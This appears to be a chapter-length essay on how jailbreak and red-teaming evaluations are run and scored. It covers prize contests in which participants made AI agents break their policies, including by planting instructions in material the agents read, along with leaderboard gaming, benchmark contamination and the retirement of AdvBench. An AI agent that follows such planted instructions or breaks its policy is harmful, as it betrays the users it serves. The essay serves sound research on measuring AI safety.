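Most shared tasks in language processing publish a ranking, and researchers use a high rank to show funding agencies that their work is excellent. *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) describes the problems this can cause. Teams may describe their systems vaguely to keep an advantage for next year. They may report only what worked, leaving others to repeat their failures, or withdraw when they expect a low rank. They may also tune a system to the scoring formula in ways that make it less useful in practice. Some organizers enter their own tasks, although they have seen the data before anyone else.

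These were mostly concerns about what might happen. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, looked for evidence in about 100 shared tasks held between 2014 and 2016. They converted each team's place to a scale from 0 for first to 1 for last:

(rank − 1) / (number of teams − 1).

| Type of team | Teams | Average place on this scale | Published a description |
|---|---|---|---|
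| No company members | 732 | 0.52 | 89.5% |
| Some company members | 85 | 0.22 | 95.3% |
| Only company members | 93 | 0.23 | 96.8% |
| Organizers of the task | 56 | 0.08 | 98.2% |

Organizers did extremely well. Nissim and colleagues suggest this is because they mostly entered small tasks, with 3.5 teams on average. That can't be the whole explanation, since the scale already adjusts for the number of teams, and a team placed at random would average 0.5 however many teams entered. Organizers of a small, specialized task may be the leading experts on it, or their early access to the data may have helped, but the counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

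Companies were slightly more likely than universities to publish a description, which is some evidence against the worry about secrecy, although a published description can still be vague. The evidence on withdrawal is thin. In the survey behind *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, only 5 of 167 respondents had considered entering a task and then pulled out. They cited the workload, poor documentation, unfinished systems and other commitments. None mentioned fear of a low rank, but some people won't admit to embarrassment, even anonymously.

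Parra Escartín and colleagues propose ranking only the top half of the systems, so that no team is publicly placed last. Nissim and colleagues care more about progress than about fairness. They would let teams use any data and software in the main competition if they shared it all afterwards, and would add a separate track for teams that cannot share theirs. They also want organizers to require teams to report what did not work.

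Applying the sharing rule to jailbreaks would mean publishing working attacks, which is a bad idea. Reports of failed attacks are much safer to publish and at least as useful. If a team tries six attacks on a model and writes only about the one that worked, readers learn that the model is vulnerable but not that it resisted the other five.

### Ten years of gains that did not add up

Because TREC's collections are public, any researcher with a new method could compare it with the best earlier result on the same data. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, checked whether researchers made this comparison. They collected the scores reported on TREC collections in papers from two major retrieval conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008).

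Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the team found little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Authors often chose to improve on baseline systems that were worse than the median system in the original TREC round.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by the same group, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, gives more of the numbers. The survey covered 108 papers, 90 of them about making search more effective. Only three papers contained a score above that of the best automatic run in the original TREC round. On the TREC-7 collection, Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published since its release. Papers that seemed to use the same data did not always do so, because authors had split and recombined 11 basic collections into 83 different ones. Scores kept rising on only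 one task, a web search task from 2003.

Every paper can report a gain even when the field's best results don't improve. As an invented example, suppose the median run in the original TREC round scored 0.22 and the best scored 0.30. One paper later raises a baseline from 0.18 to 0.20, another raises a different baseline from 0.19 to 0.21, and a third goes from 0.17 to 0.20. Each paper can report a gain of more than 10%, yet all three results are below the old median. Nobody knows whether combining the three methods would raise the score to 0.26 or leave it at 0.21.

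Armstrong and colleagues found that gains from common techniques added up on average, though not always. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, got a much worse result with newer techniques. They applied nine ways of making search results more varied to 71 runs from TREC's web track. Three of the nine had the advantage of TREC's own list of subtopics for each query. By one of the two measures, each of these three significantly improved 17 or 18 of the 19 weakest runs, but at most 3 of the 10 strongest. Techniques that used no subtopics tended to make the strongest runs significantly worse. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore weak evidence that a method would help a good system.

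The same paper corrects a common reading of the 2009 survey, whose graphs many researchers had cited as proof that search had not improved at all. Almost no published result in those graphs beat the best TREC score, but that score usually came from a system that had read a long description of each topic, while many of the published experiments used only the short title. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only title-only results, some papers had beaten the best TREC score on each collection they re-examined, and most had on two of the collections. The claim of no improvement was therefore too strong, although Zobel and colleagues also found little or no improvement when they rescored old runs.

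The finding about weak baselines has held up better. Kharazmi and colleagues found that none of seven papers from 2010 to 2012 on varied search results used a baseline from the strongest third of the score range. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), published years after the original warning, found no upward trend in the published scores on another TREC collection. That result does not cover rankers developed since then.

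Shared data let researchers compare their results but did not require them to. Lin (2018) contrasts this with language processing, where authors customarily copy the results table from the previous paper and add their own row, and reviewers would probably reject a paper with hand-picked comparisons. The fields differ in what reviewers demand rather than in whether data is shared.

Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of past runs so that authors and reviewers could look up the best earlier score. But they recognized that few new methods were competitive with established systems. Authors who used the database honestly would risk having their papers rejected, so no individual author had a reason to be the first to use it.

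### Do jailbreak papers have the same problem?

Conditions in jailbreak research are the same or worse. Retrieval researchers at least agreed on how to score a run, whereas jailbreak researchers usually choose their own requests, target models, competing attacks, number of attempts and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of 392 responses per request with one, in which the single response is effectively a weak baseline. Most researchers probably do not intend to mislead, but they tune their own attack for months and then run someone else's with its default settings.

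It is unknown whether the outcome is also the same. There seems to be no survey of jailbreak papers like the one from 2009, and one would be harder to carry out because target models keep changing, whereas a TREC collection from 1998 is the same today. A flat success rate over three years might mean that attacks had improved as fast as defences. There is also some evidence that individual published success rates are sound, though comparisons between attacks are more doubtful. When Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, most came fairly close to the published rates.

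A researcher could do a small version of the survey by collecting every paper that attacks the same older open model with AdvBench requests and noting the success rate each paper reports for GCG, a common baseline. If authors promoting a new attack consistently get lower rates for GCG than neutral testers do with the same budget and judge, they are using weak baselines. Until someone does this, the parallel is a strong warning about method but only weak support for the claim that jailbreak research has stood still.

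### Paying people to attack

Research teams want papers, so they favor attacks that are new and can be written up. Contests with cash prizes attract other people. The best-known series is the Arena, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) announced the first contest, which offered $40,000 in prizes and challenged participants to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. Winners would also get priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan.

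The contest of March and April 2025 was much larger. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* lists $171,800 in prizes, paid for by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by staff of Gray Swan and the institute, describes how it worked:

1. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios in which an AI agent has simulated tools and a policy to follow, such as keeping medical records private.
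2. They put 22 models behind these agents and hid the models' names from the participants.
3. For four weeks, participants tried to make the agents break their policies, either by talking to them or by planting instructions in material the agents would read. New scenarios appeared every week.
4. An automated judge ruled on each attempt at once, and participants could appeal to government experts.

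Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its policies repeatedly in every type of scenario. The success rate per session was 5.7% when attackers talked to the agent and 27.1% when they used planted material. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses.

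Gray Swan and the institute then built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten, most failed in nearly all. This result is partly circular, since the attacks had already worked on most of these models, but two models that had not been in the contest also failed. The team planned to keep the benchmark private and update it from later contests, which makes it one of the few jailbreak tests with something like TREC's yearly renewal.

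The prize money was modest and, if divided equally, would have come to about $86 per participant for a month of work. Some people evidently have other reasons to take part. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes a security engineer at a games company who entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, at first because he found it funny to see the models fail. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly challenges, offers a public track record that can lead to paid security work.

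In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, limited to planted instructions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection AI also made one of the targets. Its stated reasons, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), are to support the safety ecosystem and improve future models and safeguards.

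Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for it. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up the web page or document the agent will read. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said that without the company's efforts to keep them engaged, "it definitely would be shrinking."

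His company supplies skilled attackers, so he has an interest in presenting them as scarce, and he gave no count of them. The published numbers are at least compatible with his account. A later Arena contest on planted instructions had 464 attackers (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*), compared with almost 2,000 in the spring 2025 contest. But the later contest was narrower, which could explain much of the difference.

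If he is right, the results of successive contests are hard to compare. Suppose 5% of attempts against a model succeed this year and 2% succeed next year. The model may have become safer, or the best attackers may have left for better-paid work. Reporting how many of the previous year's successful attackers returned would help distinguish these explanations.

### What prizes select for

The 2025 contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Paying by the number of successes gives participants good reason to find one attack that works and reuse it with small changes. One reusable attack from the contest worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Gemini model and in a third of them on two models from other developers. The contest's 62,000 successes therefore represent far fewer than 62,000 different weaknesses.

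Speed prizes discourage attacks that take weeks to prepare. They also affect comparisons between models. The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, when participants had already had plenty of practice, and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Hiding the models' names helped the comparison by keeping attackers from concentrating on the most famous company.

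None of these prizes depended on how much harm an attack would do. A criminal might spend a month on one attack that empties a bank account, while a contestant does better with fifty attacks that each make an agent break a minor rule. Contestants may also save their best ideas for a later contest with larger prizes, although nobody can measure how often that happens.

A contest's rules can make attacking harder than it is in reality. In a Microsoft contest, participants sent emails designed to manipulate an AI assistant but could not see the assistant's output. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), one grand prize winner objected that a real attacker would test on their own accounts first. Microsoft agreed that some real attackers could see the output, but pointed out that participants had succeeded without seeing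 it.

Organizers can reward more than the number of successful attacks. The SaTML contest paid more for defences that few teams could break. Gray Swan's DEF CON 33, a small contest at a hacker conference, offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. The contest with 464 attackers required them to hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is closer to what a criminal would want. A campaign could divide its prize money among several such goals. Most contests count successes, probably because judging originality or harm takes people and time.

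Sponsors also influence what gets attacked. Planted instructions are a commercial problem for companies that want customers to let agents read email and browse the web, which helps explain why developers pay for contests about them. A contest on bad advice to people in a mental health crisis might need other funding. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public sees only the testing done with safeguards on.

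Gray Swan, the organizer, also has competing interests. Its *Latest News* reports that the company has raised $40 million and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Alarming results help it sell protection, unless they humiliate a customer. Employees of all three developers co-wrote the paper on the later contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Their knowledge of the models is valuable, and government institutes from the US and the UK also took part, but a developer's staff should not have the final say on how to present its results.

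### Developers and the value of a rank

A high rank helps a developer sell a model, and a low one can embarrass the company for months. The best-documented case of how developers respond to this pressure comes from Chatbot Arena, which does not test safety and is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model.

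In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 providers and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. The team saw no private versions from universities.

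The best of several leaderboard scores is partly luck, as is the lowest of several measured attack success rates. With 27 equally good versions, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average, or 20 points if the standard error is 10 points.

To see the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

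LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators say that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows and that this policy has been public since March 2024. They call the gap between the two identical entries ordinary statistical noise. They are right about the gap, but a developer can exploit such noise by publishing only the best of many scores.

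The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The estimates differ partly because LMArena's is for identical versions, whose scores differ only by luck, while Singh and colleagues' versions also differ in quality.

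LMArena considers it good for a leaderboard to help developers find their best version, which is fair when users then get that version. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, but users who tried it were puzzled because it did not seem that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version, optimized for conversation.

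The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it did not address the main complaint. If a company can discard dozens of scores and keep the best, the leaderboard rewards it for trying many times, and readers never learn how the other versions scored.

Singh and colleagues also have a stake in the leaderboard. Several work for Cohere, which competes on it, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this interest, and the count of private versions does not depend on it.

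Taking part also gives developers data. The team estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes. When the researchers trained a small model with a large share of Chatbot Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test uses a language model as its judge and is not the leaderboard itself. The result still suggests that frequent participants can learn what scores well on a test. In a jailbreak contest, developers who received the successful attacks before their rivals would have a similar advantage in the next round.

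Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to about three private versions at a time. LMArena has made a narrower promise to treat a released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes remove the luck from the score but don't show how many versions the developer tried.

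A jailbreak campaign could adopt both ideas. After a developer chose a version, the organizer would test it again on prompts that played no part in the choice, and would publish the score along with the number of versions tested. These measures would not work if developers could decline publication after seeing a bad result. They also would not catch a developer who entered a more cautious model than the one it sells. The organizer could check for this by buying access as an ordinary customer and testing that model.

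## When to retire a benchmark

People who score well on a benchmark have little reason to stop using it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and undercuts a company's earlier claims, and that the old benchmark's makers may want to protect their work. Old benchmarks therefore tend to stay in use until someone decides to retire them.

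Retiring a benchmark means announcing that people should stop using it for a stated purpose. San Joaquin and colleagues call this deprecation and distinguish full deprecation from partial deprecation, which keeps the sound parts of a benchmark and corrects or removes the rest. In MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed but in only 6.49% of questions overall. In a case like this, retiring one part may be enough.

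A benchmark can also become less useful without anyone retiring it. It is saturated when scores are so close to the limit that they no longer separate systems. Jailbreak benchmarks can saturate at either end of the scale, since a set on which every model scores 0% can't show which model is safer, and one on which every attack scores 100% can't show which attack is stronger. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has been trained on its test items, which may be true of one model and not another. It is neglected when nobody maintains it, as with the many stale repositories in Solanke's catalogue. It is replaced when a newer benchmark exists for the same purpose, though researchers may ignore the newer one. Any of these can be a good reason to retire a benchmark, but users still have to be told to stop using it.

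### TREC drops its main task

TREC's main task, ad hoc retrieval, ended after TREC-8 in 1999, but for none of these reasons. It was one of TREC's first two tasks and ran for eight years, with hundreds of experiments, according to Harman's *The TREC Ad Hoc Experiments*. NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* lists the task as dropped in 2000 and gives no reason, but the organizers' descriptions of TREC-8 suggest two.

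By 1999, TREC had two reasons to retire its ad hoc task. The first was that the planned work was complete. NIST's *The TREC-8 Tasks* describes 1999 as the final year of a three-year effort to build a single collection with 150 topics. The second was that participants had moved on to TREC's more specialized tracks. *Overview of the Eighth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-8)* (Voorhees and Harman, 1999) reports that the seven tracks together accounted for most of that year's experiments. Sixty-six groups took part in TREC-8, but only 41 entered the ad hoc task.

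Saturation can't have been the reason, because the best automatic run in 1999 had a mean average precision of 0.33 out of a possible 1. Assessors disagree too much for any system to reach 1, but the best manual run scored 0.47, so automatic systems still had plenty of room to improve.

The yearly contest ended, but researchers kept using the collection. TREC's 2004 Robust track reused the same documents with additional topics, and the 2022 check with neural systems found that the collection still scored them fairly. It could also still separate systems. On the original judgments, Voorhees and colleagues ranked the best of their three neural models only 52nd of 134 runs, although they had not tuned the model for this collection.

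TREC's ad hoc task came back under other names. Soboroff's timeline of TREC groups the Ad Hoc, Robust, Core and Deep tracks together. Organizers started the Common Core track largely so that newer kinds of retrieval system could contribute to new ad hoc collections. Organizers who retire a jailbreak benchmark should therefore specify what they are ending, such as the contest, the use of the requests, or only one kind of claim based on them.

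### Comparing scores after the test changes

When organizers replace a test, scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. In TREC's question-answering track, scores fell in 2000 even though, according to NIST, "systems were performing better." The questions had become harder because they now came from real users.

The ad hoc task had the same problem for eight years. Mark Rorvig (1999), in *Retrieval Performance and Visual Dispersion of Query Sets*, reports that scores started high, then declined, especially in the fifth round, and returned to their initial level only in the seventh and eighth. Rorvig links the decline to the topics, since scores were lower in years when the topics differed more from each other. Anyone who compared only the yearly scores would have concluded that search had not improved since 1992.

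The SMART group's frozen systems showed otherwise. With eight yearly versions and eight yearly collections, the group had 64 combinations to compare. Comparing versions on one collection shows whether the system improved, and comparing one version's scores across collections shows which collection is harder. The doubling of scores reported by Voorhees held on every collection.

The gain appeared on every collection, including the one from 1999. By then the developers had studied the collections from earlier rounds, so part of the gain on those could have come from tuning. But they had no judgments for the 1999 topics when they submitted that year's runs, so tuning to those judgments can't explain the gain on the 1999 collection.

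A jailbreak campaign could do the same with frozen target models, but it would also have to freeze the attacks, because they change too. The following table shows invented attack success rates. Its frozen model is the one a developer released in year 1, and the organizer has kept a copy of the weights.

| | Old requests, old attacks | Old requests, new attacks | New requests, old attacks | New requests, new attacks |
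|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model from year 1 | 40% | 60% | 42% | 62% |
| Same developer's model in year 3 | 2% | 5% | 20% | 45% |

On the new test, the newer model scores 45% and the frozen model 62%, an improvement of 17 points. If the organizer published only each year's result on that year's test, the developer's score would rise from 40% to 45% and its model would seem slightly less safe, because the new test is much harder. The old test exaggerates the improvement, showing a fall from 40% to 2%.

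The middle columns help explain the exaggeration. New attacks raise the frozen model's rate by about 20 points with both old and new requests. They raise the newer model's rate by 25 points with new requests but only 3 with old ones. The newer model apparently refuses the old requests almost regardless of how an attacker presents them, which suggests that it has adapted to those specific requests.

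To fill in such a table, an organizer has to save attack programs that still run, not just finished prompts, because the old attacks must run on requests written after them. The settings and any helper models must also stay the same, and the same judge must score all the responses. If a better judge appears later, the organizer can use it to rescore the saved responses.

A complete record would soon require many responses. After eight years, with one model, one attack set and one request set from each year, there would be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. If each request set had 200 requests and each attack set had one attack, a single attempt at each would produce 102,400 responses. Keeping only the first and latest of each would reduce the combinations to 8. The frozen model will also need replacing once nearly every attack succeeds on it, and the organizer should run the old and new reference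 models side by side for at least one round so that their results can be compared.

### A new test every year, or one long-lived test

Language processing has tried two ways of renewing its tests. One is to replace the test set every year, as the machine translation campaign WMT does. Each set is meant mainly for that year's evaluation, so it hardly matters if systems train on it afterwards. Building a new set every year is expensive, and scores from different years are hard to compare. The online translation services that WMT includes are poor reference points across years because their operators can change them at any time.

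GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks released in 2018, was meant for long-term use, with a public leaderboard where researchers could compare their results with all earlier submissions. Within about a year, the best models had passed the score of non-expert humans. SuperGLUE followed in 2019, keeping GLUE's two hardest tasks and adding harder new ones. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE in early 2021.

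GLUE's approach gives a continuous record while the test lasts, but someone has to notice when it is no longer useful and build a successor. SuperGLUE kept two of GLUE's tasks, which provide only a limited basis for comparing results across the two benchmarks.

WMT's practice of building a new test set each year suits jailbreak benchmarks better than GLUE's fixed test set. A GLUE score near the limit reflected at least some skill at the tasks, whereas a developer can lower an attack success rate by training a model to refuse the listed requests. Harmful requests are also cheaper to write than professional translations, although people still have to check them. Running the same frozen models on each year's requests could provide the continuity that WMT's yearly scores lack.

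### OpenAI gives up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, then writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI made this set in 2024 because the original SWE-bench was faulty. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original problems to find sound ones.

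In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

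Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so 80.9% was much closer to the practical limit than it looked. A score above that limit could be a sign that the model had memorized answers.

OpenAI found such signs in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, the model mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly identified the software version the setting belonged to. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem, with up to 15 turns to adjust its approach. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes word for word.

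GPT-5 had the correct fixes while asking its questions, so it could have revealed them, but OpenAI used a second judge to check for this. The models may also have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from the benchmark, but that would inflate scores in the same way. OpenAI is not neutral, because it competes on this benchmark, but its evidence counts against its own model as well as its rivals'.

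The announcement is a good example of a retirement notice because it limits the decision to measuring progress in the most capable models, publishes the evidence, and recommends an alternative, SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It did not end all use of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but describes Epoch AI's own tests on 484 of the 500 problems.

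San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a sample retirement notice for the original SWE-bench, using real faults but an invented timetable. In the notice, dated May 2025 and effective that November, they told users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who switched in November would have had only three months before OpenAI abandoned Verified. A replacement therefore needs its own retirement plan from the start, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend for every new benchmark.

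### What does a rate near zero mean?

Nguyen and colleagues were still using AdvBench in October 2026. If a new model refuses all 520 of its requests, it may have become better at recognizing harm. It may instead have memorized the requests, which have been public for more than three years, or learned to refuse familiar phrases.

A harmless example shows how to distinguish these explanations. A model is trained not to reveal the endings of detective novels, and the published list contains questions of the form "Who is the murderer in this novel?" A tester could try three other kinds of question.

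| Question | Model that really protects endings | Model that memorized the list | Model that reacts to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed question in quite different words | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| The usual wording, but about a novel not on the list | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| A harmless question with the same key words, such as the Latin for "murderer" | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

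Real models will show a mixture of these patterns, so the tester should compare rates over many questions, and preferably compare them with a frozen model's rates. The reworded questions should be as plain as the originals, because questions that disguise what the tester wants become attacks and test something else.

The tester may also have stopped too early. Llama 2's success rate of zero on the plain requests rose when the requests were repeated. Zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 6% per attempt. Memorization is unlikely to explain the initial zero, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month AdvBench came out.

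Qwen3-8B, a later model, also scored zero on the plain requests. But an attack that uses fictional scenarios succeeded half the time on the same 50 requests, so the zero did not mean that the model would withhold the harmful content under attack. The zero is also weak evidence of memorization, since a model can learn to refuse plainly worded requests without having seen this list.

### Testing AdvBench against published criteria

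San Joaquin and colleagues propose seven criteria for deprecating a benchmark. They offer these as flexible guidance without thresholds and expect precedents to build up, as in case law. The table applies each criterion to AdvBench.

| Criterion | Meaning for a jailbreak benchmark | Does AdvBench meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores no longer separate current models or attacks | For plain requests to some models; not under attack |
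| Contamination | Models saw the requests in training | Probably, but unproven |
| Statistical bias | Some kinds of request count too heavily | Yes |
| Labelling errors | Requests are not really harmful, or the judge is often wrong | Yes, especially the original judge |
| Obsolete task | The question no longer matters | No |
| Invalid assumptions | The test relies on something now known to be false | Yes |
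| Changed meaning | Views of what is harmful have shifted | No clear evidence |

AdvBench is less saturated than its age suggests. In Fang and colleagues' tests on its requests, success rates against a single model ranged from zero to 82%. With a range that wide, researchers can still use the requests to compare the strength of attacks that start from them.

Contamination is harder to assess. In a simpler version of OpenAI's check, a tester could give a model the first half of each request, measure how often it produces the exact second half, and compare that rate with the rate for requests written after the model was trained. But a model may refuse to continue a harmful sentence even if the sentence was in its training data, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the benchmark is uncontaminated.

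AdvBench's bias is clearer. It covers a narrow range of topics and has many near-duplicate requests. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests that earlier researchers had selected to remove the repetition.

Near-duplicates make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 520 requests consist of 52 groups of ten, and a model always treats every request in a group the same way. The tester then has only 52 independent observations. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 520 independent requests. AdvBench's duplicates are unlikely to be that uniform, but any calculation that treats its 520 requests as independent will understate the uncertainty.

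San Joaquin and colleagues consider partial deprecation suitable for this kind of bias because resampling can correct it. The 50-request selection already amounts to an unofficial partial deprecation. But no notice tells researchers to use it, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* used all 520 requests in 2026.

AdvBench has errors in both its requests and its scoring. A small web-search check by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that many successful attacks on AdvBench obtain nothing dangerous. The original scoring method also counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack showed that such answers are not always successes.

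The strongest argument for keeping AdvBench is continuity with the early attack papers. Its faults are also well known, while a new benchmark has faults that nobody has found yet. These are good reasons to keep the requests available, but not to keep using the old scoring rule or to treat a low score as evidence that a current model is safe.

Partial retirement of AdvBench therefore seems right. Under one possible notice, researchers would stop using the refusal-phrase judge immediately and stop reporting rates on all 520 requests after perhaps six months. They would also stop using AdvBench as evidence that new models are safe. They could keep using the 50-request selection to compare new attacks with old ones, provided they score saved responses from both with the same judge.

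The notice should also explain how to read earlier results, as San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. For AdvBench, readers would treat the many published rates based on refusal phrases as rates of non-refusal, not of successful attack. If researchers kept the model responses, someone could score them again. Without the responses, nobody can reliably correct the old figures, because the size of the error depends on the attack.

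## Who runs a shared jailbreak test

Anyone can propose retiring AdvBench, but no organization has the authority to make researchers stop using it. NIST could end TREC's main task because NIST ran it. Several organizations now do part of NIST's job for jailbreak testing. They differ in who funds them, what they disclose and how they update their tests.

### What an organizer has to supply

TREC depended on its organizer for at least four things. A jailbreak campaign needs all four, and also a safe place to keep its material.

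| What the organizer supplies | How NIST did it for TREC | What is harder with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Money for judgments | Paid assessors, at first with DARPA's support | Every new model needs new verdicts |
| Continuity | Has held a round every year since 1992 and keeps the old runs | Companies change or withdraw models within months |
| Independence | Sells no search engine | Many of the experts work for the developers |
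| Authority over definitions | Wrote down what counted as relevant, and its assessors decided | Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful attack |
| Secure custody | Rarely needed, apart from the private mail in the spam track | The prompts and responses can themselves be dangerous |

NIST relied on DARPA, volunteers and the participants for some of this work, but it alone made the final decisions. It had no product to sell, and it remained in place from one year to the next.

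Some of these functions conflict in jailbreak testing. The companies that could most easily pay for judgments make the models under test. Outsiders also have less reason to accept an organizer's definitions if it keeps its material secret, because they can't see how it applies them.

### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons has come closest to filling the whole role. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe it as a nonprofit, established in 2020, that grew out of a community measuring the speed of machine learning systems. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Volunteers in open working groups agree on things like harm categories and prompts, while contractors make most business and infrastructure decisions. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* thanks sponsors for making its safety benchmarks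 possible and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organizations whose people have worked on them.

The jailbreak benchmark extends AILuminate, which tests how safely chatbots answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Its main measure, the Resilience Gap, is

safe-response rate without an attack − safe-response rate under attack.

A negative gap means that the model gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

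Version 0.5, from October 2025, was a draft to test the method. Goel and colleagues ran 39 text models on 1,200 seed prompts. Under attack, the average safe-response rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model scored lower, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. The team did not name the models because MLCommons reports results anonymously while a benchmark is in development. They chose the models for convenience, starting from a list of the 100 leading open models and skipping any that failed to run.

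The draft's result also depended heavily on the choice of attacks. Two attacks had a large effect on the average score, and the weakest had almost none. Since each attack counts equally, an organizer can shrink the average gap just by adding weak attacks.

Version 0.7 dealt with that problem. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal, et al., February 2026) classifies attacks by how they work into 17 types in eight categories, with rules that assign each attack to exactly one type. MLCommons stressed that this was not a benchmark release, and it included no new scores. An organizer with such a list can at least state which kinds of attack a test covers and which it leaves out.

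### Version 1.0

For the first complete run, in October 2026, Maple and colleagues ranked suitable open-weight models on one hosting service by the previous month's downloads and took at most one per developer in each of two size classes. This rule prevented developers from entering the best of several private versions, as some had done on Chatbot Arena. It produced ten models, but only eight remained because the hosting service changed its offering before the test was complete. Three were small (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five were larger (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7).

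To choose the 264 seed prompts, the team ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From these it took the 75 in each harm category that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked 24 per category that were short, clear and easy to transform. Models usually refuse the resulting prompts but can fail on them, so an attack has refusals to overcome. Because of this selection, the rates apply to these prompts, not to harmful requests in general.

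The team applied twelve attacks but reports results for eleven, because the judge could not score one of them properly. That attack was the only one in its category, so one of the eight categories has no result.

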